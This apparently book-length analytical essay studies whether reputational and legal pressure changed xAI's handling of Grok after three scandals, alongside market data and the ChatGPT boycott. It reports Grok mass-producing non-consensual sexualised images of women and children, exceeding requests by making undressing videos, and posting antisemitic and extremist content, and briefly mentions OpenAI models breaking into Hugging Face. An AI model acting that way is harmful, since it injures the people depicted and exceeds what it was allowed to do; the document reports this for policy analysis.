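Elon Musk's company xAI had three scandals over its chatbot Grok within eight months. The third was by far the worst, although the later scandals should have been milder than the first if bad publicity makes a developer more careful.

Grok answers users in public from its own account on X, the social network that Musk also controls, so people could hardly overlook its failures or blame the wrong company for them. That made the first two of the five conditions easier to meet than they would be for a model behind a bank's help desk.

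### Two outbursts in 2025

In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics, including claims of a "white genocide", in replies to unrelated questions. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports the explanation that someone had made "an unauthorised modification" telling Grok how to respond on a political topic. Two months later Grok began repeating antisemitic tropes, in what became known as the MechaHitler incident. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it with their prompts.

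These faults need different fixes. An unauthorised change to a chatbot's instructions calls for tighter control over who can edit them, while a chatbot that goes along with extremists needs better training. xAI could have fixed the first fault completely and still suffered the second, so the short interval between them does not alone show that it ignored the first scandal.

xAI's staffing is stronger evidence of how seriously it took the risk. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, according to which the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Other employees may have worked on safety under different titles, but a company that seriously feared another scandal could have doubled this team by hiring two or three people.

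After the July incident, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode, which lets adults create sexual content. The company marketed Grok partly as less restricted than its competitors. Some offensive output may help a company with that strategy by showing potential customers that its restrictions are looser, whereas Google could not have presented its Gemini errors as a selling point.

Regulators put little pressure on xAI in 2025. On 19 September the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for large platforms, asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. Such a request can lead to a penalty, but by itself it puts little burden on a company. The two incidents therefore come close to testing whether reputational damage alone makes a developer more careful, and there is little sign that it had that effect on xAI.

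### Sexualised images of real people

Grok's image generator became available on X in December 2025, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). Late that month, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A short written request was enough, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Most of the pictures showed women, but some showed children.

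The first explanations came from Grok's account, which posted on 1 January 2026 about "isolated cases" of pictures of minors in minimal clothing and "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent fixing, according to PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026). Because the chatbot writes the account's posts, they are weaker evidence of what xAI's managers thought than a statement by one of them. Two days later, Musk issued a warning to anyone who used Grok to "make illegal content".

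In mid-January Musk gave another explanation, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). He said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes make it do something unexpected, in which case the company would fix the bug immediately. This does not fit the evidence well, because Grok complied thousands of times an hour with plain requests, such as to put a woman in a bikini, that involved no hacking.

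| Episode | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Time until the next episode |
|---|---|---|
| South African politics, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to Grok's instructions | About two months |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Grok too eager to please, users manipulated it | About five months |
| Sexualised images, from December 2025 | Lapses in safeguards, then illegal use and hacking by users | – |

All three explanations place much of the blame on someone other than xAI's management. Virginia, which later sued, disagrees. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, says that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". No court has tested this accusation yet. If it is true, weak safeguards brought xAI new users as well as saving it money, so deterring xAI from weakening them would have taken a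 larger reputational loss.

The people harmed also had little power to punish the company. Some had posted their pictures on X and could close their accounts, but that would not remove the altered copies or stop Grok's users from making more. Others had never used X. The customers who requested the pictures got what they wanted, so this was an extreme case of the weak market penalties for third-party harm found in the share-price studies.

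### How many images Grok made

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's public account posted over 24 hours in early January. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or undressing someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day. Her count leaves out images that people made privately in the Grok app. It also covers only one day, near the height of the scandal, so a monthly total extrapolated from it would probably be too high.

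Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that one group of researchers estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images. At the rate Oh measured, Grok's public account would have needed almost nineteen days to post that many. The two estimates are compatible if posting continued at that rate for a few weeks or if people also made many images elsewhere.

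Vergnolle cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That would be less than 1% of the 3 million, but far more than the "isolated cases" that Grok's account described.

Musk said around the same time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That could be literally true without contradicting the higher estimates, because the disagreement may be partly about definitions. A researcher would count a picture of a child in a bikini and a sexual pose as sexualised, but Musk would not count it as naked, and a court might apply a third definition. His statement would also be a poor measure of the harm, because the children in such pictures are victims whether or not they appear fully naked.

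### A paywall, then partial blocks

X first limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. This was a response to political pressure, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026). A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature, and payment details may make offenders easier to trace. But the feature itself did not change, so paying subscribers could still use it to digitally undress strangers.

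Stricter limits followed late on 14 January. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that they came after concerns among regulators around the world. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* describes two limits. Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, wherever the user was. X would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal. Within these limits, paying subscribers could still make and edit images.

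Journalists soon found gaps:

- On the morning of 15 January it was reportedly still possible to make pictures of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium, according to Taylor Wessing.
- *Guardian* reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and asked for bikinis. It went further than they had asked and made short videos of the women undressing, as LBC, a British radio station, reports.
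- In February nine Reuters reporters tried a series of prompts. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* found that the flood of pictures from the public account had stopped, but that the chatbot still complied even after warnings that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. The Independent adds that it edited photographs after hearing that they showed abuse victims.
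- In April NBC News found Grok still publicly generating sexualised images, including of actors and pop stars.

These tests show what Grok could still do but don't measure how often ordinary users got it to do so. A few reporters looking for failures will find some in almost any image generator. The February test is more informative than most because it compared two parts of the same service after the same announcement. The public account, where everyone could see the results, had improved much more than the private chatbot, so xAI's reputation was better protected than the people in the pictures. That is what one would expect if xAI was trying to end the scandal, since a private picture is less likely to reach the news, but it may also have been easier to restrict one account than every version of Grok.

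### Official action up to December 2026

Governments reacted much faster and more forcefully than they had in 2025.

- Early 2026: Authorities in Britain, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded the removal of images or temporarily blocked Grok, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.
- 12 January: Ofcom (2026), Britain's media and online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, a week after first contacting the company.
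- January: California's attorney general began an investigation. Barmann had found no update on it by late November.
- 26 January: European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.
- February: Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of X's use of personal data in the EU, opened an inquiry. So did Britain's data-protection authority.
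- 17 February: Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
- March: Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action.
- 20 April: Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who wanted to question him about alleged abuse of algorithms, fraudulent data extraction and complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material.
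- 14 October: Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties concerning illegal content.
- 23 November: Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns both X and xAI.
- 2 December: An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply.

The Commission had not decided its case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. Ofcom's case was still open at its October update, when the regulator promised more news before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds for a violation, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond before it decides, so a final decision could take some time.

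On 5 December 2025, weeks before the flood of images, the Commission announced a €120 million fine against X for reasons unrelated to Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks, which could expose users to scams. The decision also covered advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

At the 10 per cent discount rate used in the earlier examples, delaying a fine by a year reduces its present value by only about 9 per cent, so a slow fine can still deter. Whether the company expects to pay at all matters more. In September 2026 the American Justice Department backed X's attempt to annul the €120 million fine, the second time in three months it had intervened to defend one of Musk's companies. If Musk expects similar help with Grok, he may give the European cases less weight than their maximum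 penalties suggest.

### Where the law reaches and where it does not

Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits when applied to AI chatbots, and concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The law concerns services on which users share content with one another, so Ofcom can more easily examine how X handled the images than why xAI's model made them.

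In Grok's case, it may not matter much financially whether regulators fine X or xAI, because the same shareholders would bear the loss. But if a developer sold an image model to an unrelated social network, the network might pay the whole fine while the developer kept its revenue.

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing violations, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a platform, even if they would otherwise have stayed, or to make internet providers block it.

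Data-protection law helps with another weakness of reputation by protecting people whose pictures others upload, even if they have never had an account on X. The Irish inquiry concerns whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built in data protection from the start and assessed the likely effects beforehand. Customers who wanted the images had no reason to ask about xAI's and X's precautions.

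The European Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to look for risks in advance. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X may have regarded Grok as a separate product. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical connections between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included all three variants of Grok in its reports, because each was either part of X's service or a related system.

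The reports also covered the protection of minors narrowly, dealing mostly with age checks and keeping children off the platform. These measures don't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". Even if X feared for its reputation, following these assessments could hardly have prepared it for the scandal.

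The Grok scandal also prompted the EU's ban on nudification tools. Supporters of a ban can argue that regulating the product prevents harm, whereas removing images afterwards depends on victims finding them. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. Her argument is convincing for X, which already had to assess its risks and left out the most important one, but less so for the many small websites that the strongest parts of the Digital Services Act do not cover.

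*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the problem lies on sites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. The researchers searched 200 of these sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Fifty members, 46 of them women, appeared in such material or were associated with it, often indirectly. The researchers found manipulated sexual images of eight women still online. They also found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which placed a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

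They want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. They also recommend that app stores, payment providers and hosting companies check who they serve. Many of the websites are small and based offshore. Sites that advertise fake pornography also have no good reputation to lose, and reputational damage can only discipline a company that wants to be respected, at least by the people it depends on.

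### Whether X and Grok had changed by October 2026

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, gave the most favourable account of X's response. On 20 October he told the British Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the regulator wanted to change companies' behaviour and had "some good early examples of that with things like X, which has changed" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

Cheshire was speaking about X in general. In May, in a commitment unrelated to the Grok case, X had promised to review reports of suspected terrorist content and illegal hatred within an average of 24 hours, and to assess at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that X's first quarterly figures met these targets, but that Ofcom doubted whether its tools for removing the material worked well. Some of the same content seemed to reappear on the platform.

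Cheshire also had a reason to emphasise success, since he was answering complaints that Ofcom was too slow and legalistic. Later in the same answer, he used Grok as an example of how hard such cases are to investigate. "What did Grok actually do with nudification?" he asked, and said that Ofcom had not known until its investigation began. He also said that X, Meta and TikTok had sent 50 lawyers to court against Ofcom that week, so X was still fighting the regulator while it made changes.

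Reports from the same month also seem to support the opposite conclusion. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which covers Ofcom's October update, says Grok was still generating sexualised images of people without their consent. But it attributes this to Reuters, and the description matches the test Reuters reporters ran in February. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, contains no such finding.

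Ofcom did find that some accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X under certain conditions. It said this was not directly related to the Grok reports that had led to the investigation. X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of its case about protecting children from harmful content, but did not clear X of a violation.

By October, the Grok app blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, according to Punto Informatico, which notes that users can get around the block with a VPN, a service that can hide their location. The block therefore mainly hinders casual abusers. It also does little to protect a British woman if someone abroad uploads her picture.

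The evidence from 2026 therefore points to a modest improvement. The public flood ended in January and some British restrictions became tighter, but tests in February and April still found abuse. The autumn evidence is harder to interpret because Virginia and Oregon, which say the problem continues, are trying to win a lawsuit. A fair measure would require repeating a test with the same prompts.

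### Warnings to investors

In the prospectus for its planned share sale in 2026, SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to regulatory action, lawsuits, "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash" and limits on where it could sell its products. It also mentioned allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It said that investigations of such allegations could cause it to lose access to some markets, as had happened before.

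These warnings show that SpaceX knew about the danger of a feature it was still offering, though, like other companies' risk warnings, they do not show how likely it thought the losses were. Musk had said in March, two months after the scandal, that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine". Presumably he expected the looser rules to bring in more than they cost.

The Virginia lawsuit gives some idea of that cost. The state is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law and must prove the number of violations at trial. Reuters put the planned share sale at $1.75 trillion. If that figure is the value of the whole company, Virginia would have to prove 7 million violations for the penalties to reach 1 per cent of it. That is more than twice the number of sexualised images that researchers estimate Grok made worldwide. A more realistic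 100,000 violations would cost the company $250 million, or about 0.014 per cent of its value.

Such a sum would matter much more to xAI if it were a separate company, but being part of SpaceX also gives a regulator more to threaten. Reuters could not establish whether a loss of market access would affect only xAI or SpaceX as a whole. If a government responded to a scandal about Grok by restricting SpaceX's other business, the company could lose far more than it would from any fine for the images. No government had done this by the time of the prospectus.

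The two states also want stronger safeguards, which could cost SpaceX more than the damages. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety. False reassurance is therefore risky, because any promise that a problem is under control can be used as evidence in court. A company can respond by making its promises true or by promising less. The lawsuit did not surprise SpaceX, which had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

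The company responded to the lawsuits much as Musk had in January. It called child sexual abuse material "abhorrent", said it had no place on X or in Grok, and called for the prosecution of people who try to make it. Prosecuting them may well be right, but it would not require SpaceX to change Grok.

### Public outrage or legal threats

Public outrage and legal threats came at almost the same time in January 2026, so the order of events is not enough to separate their effects. The details of each change xAI made are more helpful.

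| Change | What came before it | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall for image tools | Public outcry and political pressure | Outrage |
| Public Grok account restricted worldwide | Outcry, investigations, threat of a British fine or ban | Both |
| Further limits where such images are illegal | The same | Legal threats |
| Age checks on X repaired | Ofcom's own findings | Legal threats |
| Pornography blocked in the Grok app for British users | Ofcom's investigation | Legal threats |

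The limits that apply only in certain countries are the clearest evidence that xAI was responding mainly to the law rather than to reputational damage. A picture that would disgust people in Britain would also disgust people in a country that had not banned it, and anyone could read about it in the news. A company worried mainly about its reputation would therefore have little reason to limit such pictures only where they are banned.

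The worldwide restriction on Grok's public account is different because no single country's law required it. xAI may have wanted to end the bad publicity, or to reassure the app stores, which lawmakers were asking to remove Grok. It may also have found one worldwide rule easier to apply than dozens of national ones. This restriction is the episode's most likely example of reputational discipline, though Ofcom had opened its investigation only two days earlier.

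By contrast, the threat of a fine from Ofcom was probably what led X to repair its age checks. Few people outside Ofcom and X can have known about the gap in the checks, so public anger is very unlikely to have prompted the repair. Ofcom had the power to fine the company, and X acted at once.

Comparing 2025 with 2026 also suggests that legal pressure influenced xAI more than public criticism did. The outbursts in May and July drew worldwide criticism but little legal pressure, and xAI kept its small safety team and loosened its restrictions. The images drew both criticism and legal pressure, and new limits followed within about two weeks of the first public explanations. The comparison is imperfect because sexual images of children are much more serious than offensive posts and would probably have provoked a faster response from almost any company.

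Vergnolle cites a March 2026 *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy over the images to inflate X's value. This is only a suspicion, but if it is correct, Musk would have benefited from publicity that was supposed to punish him.

But public outrage probably did restrain xAI, mostly by bringing in regulators, who could penalize the company even if its customers stayed. Ofcom says it acted on "concerning reports" about Grok, and without them it might have learned of the images much later.

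## What users, business customers, governments and app stores did

Few people appear to have left Grok over the sexualised images, and many joined. Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose in January 2026, at the height of the outrage. OpenAI faced a boycott a few weeks later, but over a military contract rather than an AI incident.

### Grok's growth during the scandal

The app analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American market rose from 14 per cent in December 2025 to 17.8 per cent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives lower figures from the same firm, 12.0 and 15.2 per cent of daily chatbot app users.

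The two versions probably differ only in which apps they count. Reuters' January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100 per cent, so they exclude other chatbots. ChatGPT has 52.9 per cent in that version and 45.3 per cent in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The lower figures for Grok and ChatGPT are both about 85 per cent of the higher ones, which fits if smaller apps had the other 15 per cent. In both versions, Grok's share grew by more than a quarter in a month.

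Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as the news broke. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Grok had risen from 44th place in Apple's App Store on the day after Christmas to fourth, and politicians were calling for its removal at the time. In February an xAI executive told staff that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure Google had given for its own image tool.

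The scandal cannot explain all of this growth, since Grok's share had been rising for a year. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, thought the main reason was promotion on X, which puts Grok on its navigation bar. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) reports that the proportion of Grok's users who also used X fell from 63 to 46 per cent over three quarters. Grok was therefore increasingly attracting people who did not use X, which gives some reason to doubt Elliott's explanation.

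### Why the measures disagree

By spring, other figures seemed to show Grok in decline.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users (Apptopia) | 12.0% in December | 15.2% in January |
| Monthly users of Grok's features (SpaceX) | 89 million at end of 2025 | 117 million on 31 March |
| Monthly downloads (AppMagic) | Over 20 million in January | 8.3 million in April |
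| Daily app users worldwide (Similarweb) | 13.9 million in March | 12.2 million in April |
| Monthly website visits (Similarweb) | 326 million in March | 203.8 million in October |

The SpaceX figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), and the download figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Social Media Today described. The daily app user counts come from Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026), and the website visit counts come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

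An app's daily users can increase while its downloads fall, because daily users include people who installed it earlier. For example, suppose an app with 10 million daily users gains 2 million downloads in a month. If half of the newcomers keep it and 500,000 older users leave, it ends the month with 10.5 million. If downloads fall by 40 per cent the next month and nothing else changes, the app still grows, to 10.6 million. The growth will stop if downloads keep falling for long enough.

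Counts of website visits exclude apps, which accounted for about 39 per cent of Grok's American users in May, by Similarweb's estimate. Market share also depends on what rivals do. Grok's share of visits to seven leading chatbot sites fell from 3.5 per cent in January to 2.8 per cent in April, even though its own visits peaked in between.

The firms' estimates also differ. Similarweb estimates that Grok had 4.5 million monthly app users in America in May, about 4 per cent of the total for the seven chatbots. Apptopia put Grok's share of daily users at 15.2 per cent in January. Grok lost users between those months, but it is unlikely to have lost three-quarters of its share. Following one firm's series over time is safer than comparing levels between firms.

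### Shame, the paywall or better rivals

Downloads fell below their level from before the scandal spread, so the decline was more than the end of a burst of curiosity. April's 8.3 million downloads average about 277,000 a day, little more than half the rate Kantrowitz gives for late December. The two figures come from different firms, and people install many apps on new phones at Christmas, so the true drop in interest may have been smaller.

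Apptopia found that Grok's American churn, the proportion of users who stop using the app, fell from 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The latter quarter included January, when the pictures were in the news every day and most users who left out of disgust would probably have done so. Apptopia also says that the male share of Grok's weekly American users, which was 82 per cent in February, had been falling, even though most of the pictures showed women, who might have been expected to leave first.

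Damage to Grok's reputation may still have put some people off. Some users may have quit while a larger number joined, and other people may have decided never to try it, so they would not appear in any count of departing users.

Social Media Today's preferred explanation is the paywall that X put on some image functions in January. *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (Lee, *Korea Herald*, 2026) lends this some support. It reports that two former xAI employees told The Information, a technology publication, that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic material or sexual role-play. Restrictions on such material would have removed one of the app's main attractions. Some engineers left because of the material, including people whom xAI had assigned to build a sexualised avatar called Ani.

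The paywall explains the timing less well. It applied on X and, as Molla noted, at first left the separate Grok app and website largely unaffected. Visits to the website kept rising until March. Later restrictions on the app may have had more effect, and Aaj News also mentions subscription limits and product changes in the spring.

Competition explains the longer decline better. Between March and April, Claude's daily app users rose from 16 million to 23 million and Gemini's from 12.4 million to 14.8 million, while Grok lost 1.7 million. From April to October, visits to Grok's website fell by 27 per cent, but those to Perplexity fell by 43 per cent and those to Microsoft Copilot by 39 per cent. Neither had a scandal like Grok's. (Copilot's comparison is a little unfair, because traffic from elsewhere in Microsoft probably inflated its spring figures.)

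By October 2026, Grok's website was getting about as many visits as in October 2025, before the flood of images, while combined visits to the seven chatbots had grown by 27 per cent. Grok had therefore lost its winter gains and missed a year of growth, but reputational damage probably explains little of this.

The harmful feature had brought xAI users. If the restrictions did drive some of them away, a manager who looked only at user numbers would have kept the feature. But generating billions of images costs money, so the effect on profit could have been quite different.

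### The boycott of ChatGPT

The boycott of ChatGPT began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and lost its contract on Friday 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. No model had failed, so the public reaction shows how customers respond to a company's conduct and is only indirect evidence of how they respond to accidents.

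Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295 per cent more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday. Claude took first place in Apple's American app store that day, and on Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

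A 295 per cent rise means almost four times as many uninstalls, but the total may still be small if few people normally uninstall the app. Suppose ChatGPT had 60 million app users in the United States, close to Similarweb's estimate for May, and 0.1 per cent of them normally removed it each day. Saturday's total would be 237,000 instead of 60,000, an extra loss of 0.3 per cent of users. Four days at three times the normal rate would mean an extra loss of 0.8 per cent. If 1 per cent normally removed it each day, the extra loss over the same four days would be 8 per cent.

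Figures on daily use suggest that the loss was nearer the lower end. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but some of that was probably an ordinary weekend dip, since many people use it for work or study. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2 per cent. The 3 per cent rise in daily users worldwide on Monday doesn't show that the boycott had failed, because Monday is a working day and most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States.

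American visits to the website look worse, down 17 per cent from the week before, but Sensor Tower compared Sunday 1 March with Monday 23 February.

Claude could grow very fast without OpenAI losing many users, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent. The cancellation campaign was also small next to ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" had gained about 10,000 followers and that a Reddit post calling for cancellations had 30,000 upvotes.

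### A decline that had begun earlier

ChatGPT was losing market share well before OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. Its share of visits to the seven chatbot sites fell from 78.0 per cent in July 2025 to 64.5 per cent in January 2026. Its share on phones fell further, from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent over the year to January, according to Apptopia.

Momentic's monthly figures allow a comparison of the periods before and after the boycott. The changes are in percentage points of web visits.

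| Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | −8.6 | +9.3 | 0.0 |
| January to April 2026 | −9.8 | +4.1 | +5.9 |
| April to October 2026 | +1.9 | −2.7 | +3.5 |

ChatGPT lost share at nearly the same pace in the quarter before the boycott as in the quarter that included it. In the earlier quarter, all of the lost share went to Gemini, while in the later one more than half went to Claude. The boycott may therefore have done more to send people to Claude instead of Gemini than to increase the number leaving ChatGPT.

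Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's share fell because the market grew while its own visits stayed roughly flat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) gives 5.35 billion visits for February, or 191 million a day. The daily average was 4 per cent lower in April, at 183.7 million, but had risen to about 195 million by October. Even if the boycott caused the whole dip, traffic had recovered within eight months.

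Consumer spending held up too. In the third quarter of 2026, ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Claude rose two places to eighth. Advertisers' trackable spending on ChatGPT also grew by 165 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Sensor Tower.

That quarter included an actual AI incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Visits to ChatGPT still rose by 11 per cent between July and October. Students returning from their holidays may explain part of the increase, and it might have been larger without the incident. But there is no sign of anything like February's boycott, although the break-in was a much clearer safety failure.

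Claude's gains lasted longer than ChatGPT's losses. Visits to its website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and reached 1.25 billion in October. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new users still visiting after six months had risen from 25 to 45 per cent.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed. That is plausible for the few days when the refusal was in the news and downloads jumped. But Claude had already climbed from 124th place in Apple's store on 28 January, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked ChatGPT for introducing advertising. Its rise in October followed the release of three new models. A full account would also have to subtract the government business that Anthropic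 lost by refusing, which download figures don't include.

### How OpenAI amended the contract

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes on the night of Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, and admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company wanted an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans.

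The new wording, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought from companies. The clause on purchased data closes a gap, since an agency might otherwise buy information about people's movements instead of collecting it itself. Altman added that the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services.

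The limits are narrower than they may sound, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for incidental surveillance and the clause does not protect foreigners abroad. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revised agreement on 3 March.

Altman had also said from the start that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the amendment may have clarified the original promise more than changed it. Still, OpenAI amended the contract within days because of how the deal looked, while customers were publicly leaving. That is good evidence that concern for its reputation disciplined its conduct. But OpenAI gave up little, because it kept the contract, and adding a clause is much easier than delaying a model.

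### Business customers

Companies choose AI more deliberately than people download an app, and they have more to lose from a supplier's scandal. In a 2026 Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents, only 7 per cent of companies were using Grok and planned to continue, compared with 40 per cent for Gemini, 48 per cent for Claude and 56 per cent for OpenAI, according to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The 7 per cent is a proportion of all the companies, so it does not show how many of Grok's business customers wanted to leave.

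The figure was even lower a year earlier, at 4 per cent, before the outbursts of May and July 2025. Grok was therefore unpopular with businesses before any of the three scandals, and slightly less so after them. In a sample of 500, the increase is from about 20 companies to 35, only slightly more than chance could easily produce. The scandals may have prevented a larger rise, given that Claude went from 21 to 48 per cent over the same period.

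Quality explains part of the gap. Enterprise Technology Research attributes much of Claude's growth to coding assistants. Momentic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models repair real software, compared with 76.7 per cent for Grok 4.20. Price does not explain the gap, because Grok's current model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for input text and less than a third as much for output text.

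Gemini complicates this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6 per cent on the same test, only about four points above Grok, yet almost six times as many companies used Gemini. SaaStr thinks the most likely reason is that many of them already had contracts with Google for office software or cloud computing. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) supports this view. Among the American business decision-makers it surveyed in July, Microsoft Copilot was the most widely adopted product at large companies, even though its website gets far fewer visits than ChatGPT's.

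The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that Claude had already reached 44 per cent of them by December 2025, so the quarrel with the Pentagon cannot have created its popularity with businesses. Four in five of the companies' technology chiefs were testing or using three or more families of models, so a company that leaves Grok out could usually have included it alongside others.

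In the same survey, 65 per cent preferred to buy from their existing suppliers when they could. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* lists their reasons as trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Reputation therefore probably has some influence, but a general preference for familiar suppliers is different from a penalty for a particular incident. Grok's weakness in business seems mostly due to its coding ability and customers' existing contracts. Confirming this would require asking the companies that considered Grok and turned it down.

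### Governments as customers

A government can punish a developer by buying from other companies, without passing a law or proving an offence. The Pentagon instead gave xAI a contract in July 2025, within days of Grok's antisemitic posts. Officials had presumably settled most of the terms beforehand, so the contract doesn't prove that they thought the posts unimportant, but it does show that they were willing to go ahead during a worldwide scandal.

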